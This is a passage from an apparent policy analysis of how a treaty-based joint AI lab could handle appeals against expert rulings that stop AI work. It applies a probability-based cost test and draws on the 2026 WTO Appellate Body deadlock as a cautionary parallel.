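| Coding model (90 days) | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 130 |

If the activities continue during the appeal, the fine-tuning run and the testers will finish before the council meets on day 40, so for those two the appeal can only set a rule for the next case. The coding work will still have at least 50 days left, so the council can stop more than half of it.

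The experts' ruling also changes p, the chance that the activity is covered, and so the result of the cost test. Suppose p was 5% before the ruling and the experts are right nine times in ten. If they clear the activity, p falls to about 0.6%, and if they rule that it is covered, p rises to about 32%. Waiting another 30 days costs 6, which puts the break-even point at 5.7%, so the lab should let cleared work continue during an appeal and keep covered work stopped.

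This is more lenient than the policy suggested by the nerve agent case, which was to hold back every clearance until an appeal ends. With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile only if p was above about 35% before the experts ruled. A lab that trusted its experts less, or faced a larger L, would have reason to hold back more often. For the coding model, experts being right nine times in ten also means little if the members never agreed on what "deployment" meant.

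If the experts have stopped the work, however, an appeal that suspends their ruling lets it resume. A World Trade Organization (WTO) case shows the danger of such appeals. On 30 January 2026, a WTO panel ruled that some American tax credits for goods with domestic content broke trade rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and so sent the ruling into what *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) calls a legal void.

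The Appellate Body has no members because the United States keeps blocking appointments. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seven vacancies. The European Union dates the loss of a guaranteed, binding appeal system to December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026).

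Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead of the defunct Appellate Body. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* compares members that joined this arrangement with those that didn't, but finds too few disputes for definite conclusions. The arrangement doesn't bind countries that stay out, and these are the ones most likely to want to block a ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the appeal.

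A joint lab could have the same problem if an appeal suspended the experts' ruling and went to a separate panel whose judges needed the approval of two-thirds of the council. The United States could lose a ruling on the coding model, appeal, block every candidate for the panel and keep using the model. To prevent this, the treaty could keep judges in office until the council replaced them, and make the experts' ruling final if the panel had not decided the appeal within 30 days.
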